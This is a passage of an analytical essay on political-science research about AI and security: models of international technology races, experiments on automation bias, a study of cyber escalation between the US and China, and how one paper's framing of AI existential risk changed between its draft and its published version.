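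In the same period, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues found this very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the government went ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb.

The case supports the model only in part. Publishing research openly can be careless, since an open paper on fission could help a dangerous rival. Fear of losing the race also cannot explain all the risks the project took. A footnote in the article cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, as noting that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

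The Soviet biological weapons program shows how secrecy and accidents can occur together. It operated in closed cities that most maps left out, and one of its laboratories caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet biologists said that fear of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviets may have been taking risks to stay ahead of a country that was no longer competing.

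The article also matches four other cases to the model's predictions:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear program | High risk: the race for long-range missiles |
| **Public information** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile program, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. Emery-Xu and colleagues argued that reliable information might have prevented it. But by their own figures, most of the buildup came after the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four missiles. The United States had 40 missiles then and more than 1,000 by 1965.

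The space race fits the predicted timing better. The United States gave its satellite program more priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and launched its own satellite four months later. However, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, the space race probably carried less risk overall than many other technology races. South Africa fits even less well because it was building a small secret arsenal, not trying to beat a superpower that was only slightly ahead.

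These cases help explain the model's terms, but they don't test the model, because they were chosen to illustrate its predictions and nobody has measured decisiveness, enmity or safety in any of them.

### What the model leaves out

The model has two states, although the 2013 version allowed any number of teams. It has one round, so a state cannot wait, learn and try again. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range, and each extra unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. These simplifications make the model solvable, but they also mean that its percentages are not forecasts for any real race.

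In the model, states also cannot choose what their rivals know. Real states boast, hide information and spy on each other, and Soviet espionage probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested studying these choices next, along with races that become more decisive over time and races in which one side misjudges how decisive the race is.

The model also doesn't let a state stay out of the race. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the common view that racing is in each country's interest whatever the other does, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race as well. The model cannot settle that dispute because it assumes both states have already entered.

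The possibility of misjudgment matters most for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid progress could create unnecessary danger by persuading governments that the race was decisive. They gave language models as an example and cited experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away. Three years later, many forecasters expected it within years. If governments come to share that view and think a small lead will decide the race, then in the model risk is high and publicity may increase it.

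### Races in which states can wait

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, allowed the race to last more than one round. In their model, each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may move up a level each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, until a state reaches the top level and can use the technology safely.

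They found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states immediately deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait too. Reducing the danger of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would stop waiting.

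This effect, called risk compensation, has limits. Once the technology is safe enough that states would use it anyway, further improvements reduce the risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high. When there were several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues studied only the least dangerous one, so real rivals could do worse.

They also found that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. They compared it to a running race. Runners who are level can win without cheating, and runners who are very far behind give up, but a runner who is somewhat behind may see cheating as the only way to win. In the model, such a laggard is dangerous when enmity is high and its technology is good enough that it could still win.

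This seems to contradict the finding that close rivals with public information are especially dangerous. The results differ because in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* model, a state that is level with its rival can improve its odds only by cutting safety, while in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that has caught up knows more and can deploy an equally powerful version at less risk. Whether to help a lagging state catch up would depend on which model fits the technology.

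In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) proposed a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

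Sharing knowledge can work where paying the laggard would not. If the leader only pays, the laggard falls too far behind to be a threat, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. When the prize is very large, though, the bargain holds only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited this draft when they recommended agreements to keep weak laggards out of races.

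### A costly peace

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by R. Daniel Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, is about war rather than accidents, but it also uses a contest success function, in which m is the attacker's advantage instead of decisiveness. The paper extends a model by James Fearon in which two states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack.

Its main result is that states can be worse off when offense has a moderate advantage than when it has a very large one. This result depends on two mechanisms. First, extra weapons make the most difference when attackers and defenders have equal chances. If attacking is much easier, the attacker will probably win anyway, so both states spend less on arms. Second, wars are shorter when attacking is much easier, because an attack is more likely to end in victory than in a stalemate that leads to further fighting.

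A large shift toward offense can then replace an expensive armed peace with a short war that leaves one state in control. The paper gives the example of China in the third century BC. After more than two centuries of war, the ruler of Qin used improved siege technology and military organization to conquer the other states in nine years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that there are only two states. Once one wins, it has no rivals left and never needs an army again, but a real conqueror usually has other neighbors. The authors urged caution and noted that leaders often expect a quick victory and get a long war, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They also thought that states would do better to unite peacefully if they could.

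### Publication status

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* is the only one of these papers from GovAI's circle known to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online on November 17, 2023, and in print in volume 68 in 2024.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* still seems to be a working paper. The November 2022 draft is marked as preliminary and not for citation, and GovAI's page for the paper lists no journal. The long list of Trager's publications in CERIS's *International governance of emerging technologies, diplomatic practice, institutional design, technology regulation* gives only the paper's year. Dafoe's own list of selected work omits it.

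It is less clear whether *The IAEA Solution* was published in a journal. GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* page labels it a journal article, but neither that page nor the CERIS list names a journal, so the label is not good evidence of publication.

The American Political Science Association's preprint site posted the first version of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, on May 28, 2021. A second version followed on October 1, 2024, with a notice that it had not been peer reviewed. Neither Dafoe's list nor the CERIS list gives a journal for the paper. Such lists can be incomplete, but the second version suggests that the authors were still working on the paper more than three years after the first.

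## Automation bias and the articles of CSET researchers

Many military decisions fall to individuals with a few seconds to act and advice from a computer, whereas models of technology races treat each state as a single decision-maker who understands the odds. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how readily people accept such advice. They found that people with some background in AI changed their answers in response to an algorithm's advice more often than people with none.

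The article appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024. When Horowitz and Kahn finished a full draft on June 30, 2023, Kahn was at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and Horowitz was at the University of Pennsylvania. A record of the journal version lists Georgetown University, so Kahn apparently joined CSET after finishing the draft and did not do the research there.

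### CSET's record in journals

CSET's publication pages and staff biographies lead to only two other articles in security or international relations journals, one from 2020 on hacking and one from 2025 on propaganda. The full number may be a little higher. For example, CSET's biography page *Lauren Kahn* mentions work in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* without a title or date. Even so, three articles since 2019 is very few for a center with about 50 staff. CSET's *Reports* page lists five reports and data briefs from October and November 2023, besides several translations of Chinese documents.

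According to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a page from the open-access tracking project COKI, CSET produced 78 academic publications from 2019 to 2024. That figure covers every field. It is only a rough guide, because the same page gives the open-access share as both 90 percent and 56 percent.

*Full-Spectrum Propaganda in the Social Media Era* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2025), published in *Security Studies*, is the clearest example of CSET research in a leading security journal. DiResta and Goldstein argued that scholars had mostly studied either fake social media accounts or state broadcasters, while states were using both. They sorted propaganda channels by whether they are open or hidden, and broadcast or social. The channels cite one another in an integrated campaign, and run at the same time but independently in a parallel one. The evidence came from leaked documents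 and case studies of the Chinese Communist Party and RIA FAN, a Russian news agency.

Josh Goldstein was a research fellow at CSET and Renée DiResta taught at Georgetown's McCourt School, according to the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda Explained*. Their article starts from a gap in earlier research and offers a new set of categories, which is what the editors of *Security Studies* ask for. The abstract in CSET's notice of the article does not mention AI.

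### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people follow their own judgment despite evidence that an algorithm does better. An observer cannot identify either error from behavior alone, since it is sensible to accept advice from a machine that is nearly always right.

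In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defense system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The system could not reliably distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and standard practice was to default to its automated settings.

Horowitz and Kahn drew on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand, to predict how a person's background in AI would affect their trust in it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people with a little background to trust it too much, and experts to know when to check its answers. They also expected people to accept advice more often if they trusted AI in general or heard that the adviser had been well tested, and less often if they were good at the task themselves.

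### Friend or enemy

The experiment had about 9,000 participants, 1,000 from each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in Russia and China, where they represented only adults in cities.

Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the airplane hidden. The last five were harder than the first five.

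After most answers, participants received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The instructions described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. In a control condition, participants got no suggestion and could not change their answer.

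Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. If half the suggestions were wrong, about half would have differed from the participant's initial answer, regardless of the participant's accuracy. Participants may therefore have switched in nearly half of the rounds where the suggestion differed from their answer.

Well-tested human analysts persuaded people most often. When the adviser was still in training, people preferred the algorithm to the human. Calling the algorithm well tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points overall, and the description mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than the typical participant did.

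More skilled participants were more independent. Those who got every practice round right switched on advice from AI 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every round wrong.

### People who know a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn measured background in three ways and combined them into an index from 0 to 1. In their draft, the estimated chance of switching on an algorithm's advice rose and then fell on every measure:

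| Measure of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, or using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The differences are modest, and it isn't clear how much background counts as "a little". In the simple averages, switching peaked at an index of around 0.2, about the average score. But the draft's statistical model, which accounts for age, education, country and other factors, implies a peak at about 0.42. More than three quarters of participants scored below that.

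These two results have different implications for training. If the peak is at 0.2, an average person who learns more about AI should defer to it less. If the peak is at 0.42, the same person would defer more at first, and a short course could do harm. The Pentagon has given more than a million people access to commercial AI tools since late 2025, so it would be useful to know which result is right.

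The evidence about experts is even weaker. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16 percent figure for the top of the combined index seems to be the model's estimate for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the model's estimate is about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background.

Switching is also not the same as automation bias. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. A person who can barely tell the airplanes apart has good reason to accept help from a well-tested algorithm.

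The appendix compares how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one with how often they did the reverse. Among participants who had done badly during practice, about half of these switches were improvements for those with little background in AI, and nearly 70 percent were for those with the most. This is better evidence that knowledge helps people use AI well, though it comes from only part of the sample.

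### From the public to cadets

The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn defended using members of the public by noting that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. They also suggested that later studies include people who work in national security.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and had a more accurate view of what AI could do. This is encouraging for armed forces, but it weakens the earlier assumption that the public is a good stand-in for the military. The result may also not carry over from an experiment to combat, where crews may be tired and under attack.

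The same paper warned that, besides automation bias, senior officers' bad decisions about which systems to use and how to use them can cause accidents even if each operator behaves sensibly. The Patriot's default settings were partly a problem of this kind. Testing individuals one at a time cannot measure this problem, so the paper proposed experiments with teams.

After joining CSET, Kahn wrote about automation bias for a different audience. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and Army and Navy air defenses. The report's subtitle, "The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop", refers to the common policy of keeping a person involved in a machine's decisions. Kahn and colleagues warned that automation bias can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, and they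 recommended changes to training, design and procedures.

### Spying or preparing to attack

CSET's earliest known article in a security journal was about misjudging a rival rather than a machine. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) asked whether hacking could turn a political crisis between the United States and China into a war. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and directed CSET's CyberAI project. Fiona Cunningham was an assistant professor at George Washington University and a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The *Texas National Security Review* published the article after two anonymous reviewers commented on it.

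A powerful cyberattack usually requires long preparation inside the target's network. The hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015, for example, first spent a long time learning how the system worked. A defender who discovers intruders often can't tell whether they are preparing an attack or only spying, and spies can become attackers without any visible sign. This is a form of the security dilemma. In a crisis, a government might assume the worst and strike before it loses the use of its own networks.

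Buchanan and Cunningham set out four ways a government might respond:

- It uses force because the intrusion itself seems so threatening. This is inadvertent escalation, since the intruder may have meant only to spy.
- It uses force because it also has other political or military reasons to do so.
- It holds back because it doesn't expect a cyberattack to do much damage.
- It takes the threat seriously but has stronger reasons to avoid a war.

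The two countries had not had a military crisis since they built cyber forces in the mid-2000s, so Buchanan and Cunningham had no case to study directly. They instead examined speeches, military textbooks, official procedures and a leaked presidential directive.

The American evidence showed that officials knew about the danger. President Obama's 2012 directive required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, even if it was only meant to gather intelligence. The Trump administration later gave military commanders more freedom. Officials had also learned how easy it is to misread an intrusion. In 1998, during tensions with Iraq, they feared that hackers in military networks could disrupt a deployment, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

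Chinese military writers recognized the same technical problem but seemed less worried about it. A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science explained that surveillance could become an attack at the press of a key, but described it as unlikely to start a crisis or a war. Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign that the Chinese military had procedures for managing the risk, and the United States and China had no hotline for military cyber incidents.

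Buchanan and Cunningham concluded that inadvertent escalation was a real risk but that their evidence didn't clearly establish it. The main weakness in the evidence is that Chinese silence about the danger has two plausible explanations. Chinese planners may have overlooked it, which would make a crisis more dangerous, or they may have judged that cyberattacks do too little damage to be worth a war. Buchanan and Cunningham thought the first explanation more likely but acknowledged that the evidence could also support the second.

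### CSET and GovAI

The three articles are about things states already do, such as using computer advice, breaking into networks and spreading propaganda. Even the two with hypothetical elements, the airplane task and the future crisis, involve existing technology. By contrast, the articles from GovAI's circle were mostly about how AI might change military power over decades, or how rivals might behave in a race for a technology not yet built.

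CSET also writes for different readers. According to its annual report, its purpose is to inform "high-stakes decisions", and its staff brief officials and advise military leaders. Some also work in government. Kahn helped develop policies on AI and autonomy at the Defense Department while on assignment from CSET, according to LLRX's *Author archives*. CSET's *Our Team* now lists Michael Sulmeyer as an affiliate. In 2020, he and the US military's top cyber commander wrote an essay defending the military's more aggressive cyber strategy.

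Officials often need an answer within weeks. Because CSET approves its own reports and doesn't have to wait for a journal's referees, it can publish while a decision is still open.

The work of the two organizations overlaps. GovAI also writes about current policy, and CSET has taken up some of the AI safety community's concerns. In the summer of 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research. Toner described the topic as increasingly central among AI insiders but largely absent from policy discussions. CSET planned more work in 2026 on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. Some researchers have worked at both organizations, including Ding, who spent a year at CSET.

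CSET presents itself as a policy research organization on security and emerging technology, not as part of the AI safety community. Its individual staff probably differ in how they see themselves, though this is harder to establish. Toner's earlier work at Open Philanthropy and GovAI clearly connects her to the community. Igor Mikolic-Torreira, CSET's first director of analysis, came from the RAND Corporation and had worked for the secretary of defense, according to LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*. Kahn came from foreign policy institutes.

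Using the term "AI safety" doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher belongs to the AI safety community. The cases in the report by Kahn and colleagues are car crashes, airliner accidents and mistaken missile launches, which worried safety engineers long before anyone organized around the dangers of advanced AI.

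## How arguments about AI risk were reframed between draft and article

A June 2022 draft of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article on technology races was mainly about AI. The article was published seventeen months later under a title that does not mention AI. This is an example of reframing, or changing how a paper presents its question, cases, actors or stakes to suit a different readership.

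Authors can reframe a paper by changing its vocabulary, for example by replacing a term that only one community uses. They can widen the range of technologies it covers, so that an argument about AI becomes one about dangerous technology in general. They can change the actors it discusses, perhaps from companies to governments. They can also drop a claim, which is the only one of these changes that necessarily alters what they argue. The others can still affect who reads the argument and what readers apply it to.

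### From advanced AI to military technology

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined two "firms or states" racing to build transformative AI. Nicholas Emery is the Nicholas Emery-Xu of the published article, and the other two authors are also the same. The main differences are:

| | June 2022 draft | Article, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
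| Title | Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races |
| Who races | Firms or states | States |
| What they race for | Transformative AI | A military technology, such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system |
| Scale of the danger | Global or even existential | Global |
| Laboratory accidents mentioned | None | An anthrax outbreak and an influenza epidemic |

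The mathematics changed much less. Both versions have the same main example, with the same threshold at which publicity becomes more dangerous than secrecy. In places the article proves more than the draft. For example, the draft showed that a symmetric solution exists for races with private information, and the article showed that there is only one. But one result got weaker. In the draft, Emery and colleagues stated as a theorem that a race in which nobody knows any capabilities is at least as safe as one in which everybody knows all of them. The article has a theorem only for the comparison with private information.

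The paper's central question changed along with its vocabulary. The draft centred on the information hazard that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found in their 2013 model, and most of its introduction explained why two of that model's assumptions were too extreme. In the article, the term "information hazard" appears once. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead argued that scholars had studied races to build up existing weapons but had no standard model of races to invent new ones. They added a review of whether arms races lead to war and cut most of a long passage on the economics of contests. They also made a change unrelated to AI, renaming a "moral hazard effect" as a "public-good effect".

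The draft was already partly written for political scientists. It opens with the same sentence as the article, on the importance of uncertainty in the study of arms races. The draft mentions biological weapons only as a comparison, while the article treats them as a second main example and discusses the falling cost of sequencing genomes and terrorists' access to pathogens. The article also adds the historical cases of missiles, satellites and South Africa's bomb.

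Some of this new material is wrong. The article dates the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk to April 1982, but it happened in 1979. It also cites a 1947 magazine article for the claim that Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about his regrets over the atomic bomb, although Roosevelt died in 1945. These errors don't affect the model, but they suggest that reframing a paper for a new field may require authors to write about subjects they know less well.

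### Why the change of actors matters

Replacing "firms or states" with "states" affected much of the paper. In the draft, a competitor's capability depended on its knowledge, effort and resources, and its beliefs about its rivals depended partly on how much computing power they could get, which describes an AI company well. In the article, capability comes from attributes such as a country's GDP and military spending.

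The examples of public and private information also changed. For public information, the draft described AI research that stayed open, perhaps because universities led it, whereas the article describes states testing hydrogen bombs where others can see them. For private information, the draft described companies that hide their progress to protect their profits, and the article uses the Soviet Union's closed cities.

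Changing the competitors to states also let Emery-Xu and colleagues study whether democracies race more carefully than autocracies, a question that would make no sense for two companies. The change was probably worthwhile for readers of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, but it was not for anyone at an AI company deciding whether to publish a model.

### The claims that disappeared

The most noticeable deletion is the phrase "even existential". An existential risk, a term common in the AI safety community, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The draft attributed the claim of existential risk to "some scholars" without fully endorsing it. The scholars it cited included Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute. The article attributes the milder phrase "global risks" to two other works, one about an AI race and the other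 Jessica Stern's 2002 article on biological weapons in *International Security*.

A deleted passage on computing power in the draft's conclusion mattered more to the argument. Emery and colleagues noted that AI systems were improving fairly predictably as developers trained them with more data and computing power. They argued that if scaling up in this way was enough to produce transformative AI, a small lead could decide the race, especially if the crucial abilities appeared suddenly. It would then be safer for AI teams or states to hide their progress. But if nobody knew which path led to transformative AI, luck would matter more and the race would be safer.

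The article keeps the general form of this argument, recommending secrecy in the final stages of a race or in a well-established field. But it replaces the draft's reason for thinking that AI might be such a case with the warning about hype, which uses language models as the example. A reader of the draft could conclude that AI laboratories should be discreet about their results, and a reader of the article that governments should be skeptical of excitement about AI. Both conclusions are consistent with the same theorem. Given how much language models have improved since 2023, the deleted passage has held up better than its replacement.

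Other claims about AI disappeared. The draft said that even the losers' "unaligned" AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, could do significant harm. The article makes the same mathematical point with failed satellite tests. The draft also discussed a dilemma for AI companies, which gain money and prestige by publishing their work but also help their competitors. OpenAI had decided not to release the code of its GPT-3 language model, and Meta had then released a model designed to replicate it. The article omits this, along with the suggestion that several countries might need to regulate the race together because laggards are more willing to cut corners.

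### What stayed

The paper's origins are still easy to see in the published article. Emery-Xu and colleagues still cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on the danger of advanced AI, though they replaced his 2013 work with his chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They also cited Ord's *The Precipice*, which has "existential risk" in its subtitle, and a report on the atomic bomb that Ord wrote for GovAI. They still named AI systems that don't do what people want as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. Both versions mention Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion could end life on Earth.

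"Global catastrophic risk" is also one of the article's keywords. Neither of the available drafts lists keywords, so this is probably an addition. The most obvious absence from the article is Bostrom's solo work. The draft cited four works he wrote alone, and the article cites none of them, although it still cites the 2013 model.

### Dating the changes

Emery-Xu and colleagues dated another draft August 26, 2023, twelve weeks before the article went online. It already has the new title, the race between states, the military technology and the anthrax outbreak, though it gives the wrong year for the outbreak. So the authors made the main changes between June 2022 and August 2023.

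This draft thanks participants at three conferences, including the 2021 meeting of the American Political Science Association, but no reviewers. The article thanks two anonymous reviewers. Referees may still have seen the paper before it was reframed. Twelve weeks is a short time for a journal to review, accept and publish an article, so the August draft may already have been a revision. Its figures and tables are at the end and its footnotes have become endnotes, as in a manuscript prepared for a journal. Another journal may also have rejected the paper earlier, and its referees may have asked for some of the changes.

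The edits made after August are more likely to reflect reviewers' influence, though a word limit could explain some of them. One of these edits changed the missile case. In the August draft, Soviet leaders know they are ahead and so build slowly. In the article, they exaggerate their arsenal in the hope that the United States will give up, and the plan backfires. The new version fits the model better, and a referee who knew the history may well have asked for it.

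Another, more important late edit removed the discussion of two restrictive assumptions about safety research from the conclusion. In the August draft, the authors had acknowledged assuming that each extra unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount and that everyone knows what the research will achieve. They added that states unsure of the benefits might spend less on safety, which would make the race more dangerous. A footnote in the June 2022 draft had stated the second assumption specifically about AI, saying that the model assumes people always know what "AI safety" looks like.

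Many members of the AI safety community worry because nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. The published model lets each state choose its safety level freely, but the article omits the draft's warning that this may be unrealistic. I think losing that warning matters more than losing the words "even existential".

 

### Strategic assets: more about AI

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* changed in a different direction. Its conclusions about AI are more definite in the *Security Studies* article than in the January 2020 draft. Both versions have the subtitle "From Oil to AI".

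In the draft of *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe gave an AI example for each of their three logics. They used large data platforms such as Amazon for the cumulative logic, AI in manufacturing for the infrastructure logic, and specialized chips for the dependency logic. They were unsure about the platform example, because extra data might soon stop adding much value. In the article, they ranked the logics, putting infrastructure first, and analyzed the trade-off in selling chip-making equipment to China. They also drew on Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance, which the draft had not cited. These changes do not look like an attempt to play down AI.

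The largest cut was a case about the Avon 2, a British jet engine that powered the country's long-range bombers in the early 1950s and was expected to earn large profits in civilian aircraft. Britain wanted to sell airliners that used it to any non-communist country, but the United States feared that the Soviet Union would obtain and copy the engine. Ding and Dafoe used the dispute to show that one asset can be strategic for two allies in different ways, since Britain would get most of the commercial benefit while the United States cared more about keeping Soviet bombers out of range.

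They didn't explain why they cut the case, but it had an obvious weakness, which they admitted in a footnote. The dispute ended in 1954, when the Soviets revealed more powerful engines they had developed themselves. Because a rival surpassed the engine within two years, it was a poor example of high barriers to entry. The article relies on the rivalry with Japan instead, and adds military software to the list of assets that American officials overlooked.

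Ding and Dafoe also made their abstract more modest before publication. In the draft, they described debates about strategic assets as "plagued by analytical confusion" and complained that people used the term to advance their own agendas. In the published abstract of *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, they wrote that the concept's ambiguity frustrates debate and conceded that their framework "cannot resolve debates about strategic assets".

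The draft also lacks the footnoted point about importance and externality that Ding and Dafoe credited to an anonymous reviewer. This addition is the only change that authors in this group are known to have attributed to a particular reviewer's comment. It made the theory more precise but did not affect how they presented AI.

Ding and Dafoe ended the draft's discussion of AI by arguing that a broad rivalry would be less likely to spoil mutually beneficial cooperation if governments knew which technologies were *not* strategic. They cited the Trump administration's steel and aluminum tariffs as a dispute over goods that mattered less than officials thought. Readers worried about an AI race might have found this argument more useful than the discussion of the jet engine.

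### Papers with less to compare

The other central articles kept their titles. Garfinkel and Dafoe were already writing for the special issue when they released their working paper on offense-defense scaling. If they reframed an argument about AI for security scholars, they probably did so before May 2019. Ding and Dafoe's working paper on electricity was already about military power, and AI was in its subtitle both before and after publication. Horowitz and Kahn wrote for security scholars from the start.

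Only one of the five articles is a clear case of authors moving a paper away from AI, and one case doesn't establish a general practice.

### Four explanations

None of the available versions of the technology race paper explains the changes, so any account of the authors' motives is an inference. Four explanations seem plausible, and more than one could be true.

Reviewers may have demanded the changes. This is well supported for the footnote in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* and plausible for the late edits to the technology race paper. There is no direct evidence either way for the new title and the switch to states. The referees' reports and the authors' replies would settle this, but journals rarely publish them.

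The authors may have been adapting the paper to political science without anyone telling them to. Political scientists study states more than companies, and they expect historical cases and a puzzle from their own literature. This explanation covers the most changes with the fewest assumptions, including the new review of arms races, the historical cases, and cuts unrelated to AI, such as the passage on the economics of contests.

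The authors may have changed their minds, perhaps coming to see the model as a general theory of dangerous technology, with AI as one example. Events seem less likely to have reduced their concern about AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two drafts, which led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. If they went on describing AI as a possible existential risk in their writing for other audiences in 2022 and 2023, a change of mind would be an unlikely reason for deleting the phrase.

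Or they may have feared that referees would dismiss talk of human extinction as science fiction. The deletion of "even existential" and of Bostrom's solo works fits this explanation, but the keyword and the references to Yudkowsky and *The Precipice* do not.

Caution and fit with the discipline are hard to tell apart because they would lead to many of the same edits. But a cautious author would mainly cut the alarming parts, while an author adapting to a new field would cut anything unfamiliar to its readers. Emery-Xu and colleagues cut a good deal of economics that wasn't alarming and kept the mention of a possible end to life on Earth, so fit with the discipline seems the better explanation. Interviews with the authors could easily overturn this judgment.

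### Does reframing give up the point?

Someone in the AI safety community could object to the reframing with an argument like this:

1. The purpose of the research is to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI.
2. Some facts that matter for reducing this risk are specific to AI. For example, private companies build the leading systems, and nobody knows how to verify that a very capable system is safe.
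3. Reframing removes these facts from the paper.
4. Readers will not put them back.
5. The article therefore does less to reduce the risk than the draft would have done.

A claim about dangerous technologies in general is arguably stronger than one about AI alone. If it holds for every dangerous technology, it holds for AI too, and readers can accept it without first agreeing that AI is dangerous or relying on forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Authors can also compare the general claim with past nuclear and missile races, whereas there has been no race for transformative AI to study. The general framing may also reach security scholars who would not read an argument about AI risk, even if it is less faithful to the argument's original purpose.

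The reply works well against the change of title and the wider set of technologies, because readers interested in AI can still apply the model to it, and the article's introduction and conclusion both encourage this. The first premise is also questionable, since the authors may have wanted to understand arms races for their own sake.

The reply is weaker on the question of actors, because companies make many of the decisions in the AI race and can't easily use advice about hydrogen bomb tests and regime types. It is weaker still on safety research, because a general result applies to AI only if AI meets the model's assumptions, including that each competitor knows how much safety it is getting. That is a reasonable simplification for a missile test but doubtful for a very capable AI system. The authors had seen this problem, and keeping the two or three sentences about it would not have made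 their article less general.

Nobody seems to have tested the fourth premise. One way would be to count how many of the works that cite the article apply it to AI. Readers can also still find the June 2022 draft through GovAI, although its title page carries a request not to cite it.

### The papers that nobody can compare

If editors tend to reject papers that discuss existential risk, most published articles will be ones that never mentioned it or whose authors removed it, and reframing would be close to a condition of publication. But the same articles could appear if editors had no objection to the topic and authors preferred to write for the field. Distinguishing these explanations would require the rejected manuscripts, which authors seldom make public.

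Several papers on technology races by researchers connected to GovAI still seem to be working papers. Journals may have rejected them, or the authors may have moved on to other work without submitting them. Researchers who dislike reframing can also avoid journal referees by publishing through their own institute.

The drafts are a selected sample too, because authors choose which ones to make public. The technology race paper already opened like an international relations article by June 2022, and an earlier version may have looked different. Political scientists also commonly change a paper's title, cases and framing before publication. To find out whether AI papers change more than others, someone would have to compare drafts with published versions of papers on ordinary security topics in the same journals.

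## Co-authorship and ties to established scholars

Dafoe co-wrote three of the five central articles, and Trager co-wrote a fourth. Both had published on war and diplomacy for years before they worked on AI. They are better described as established security scholars who took up AI and brought younger researchers with them, rather than as outsiders to the field.

### Dafoe and Trager before AI

Dafoe's 2012 doctoral dissertation at Berkeley was about leaders' concern for their reputations as a cause of war. He later wrote about honor and Southern US presidents in *World Politics*, and published several articles on why democracies rarely fight each other. Before 2016 he was a professor at Yale, where he studied peace between great powers and taught an advanced statistics course to doctoral students, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*.

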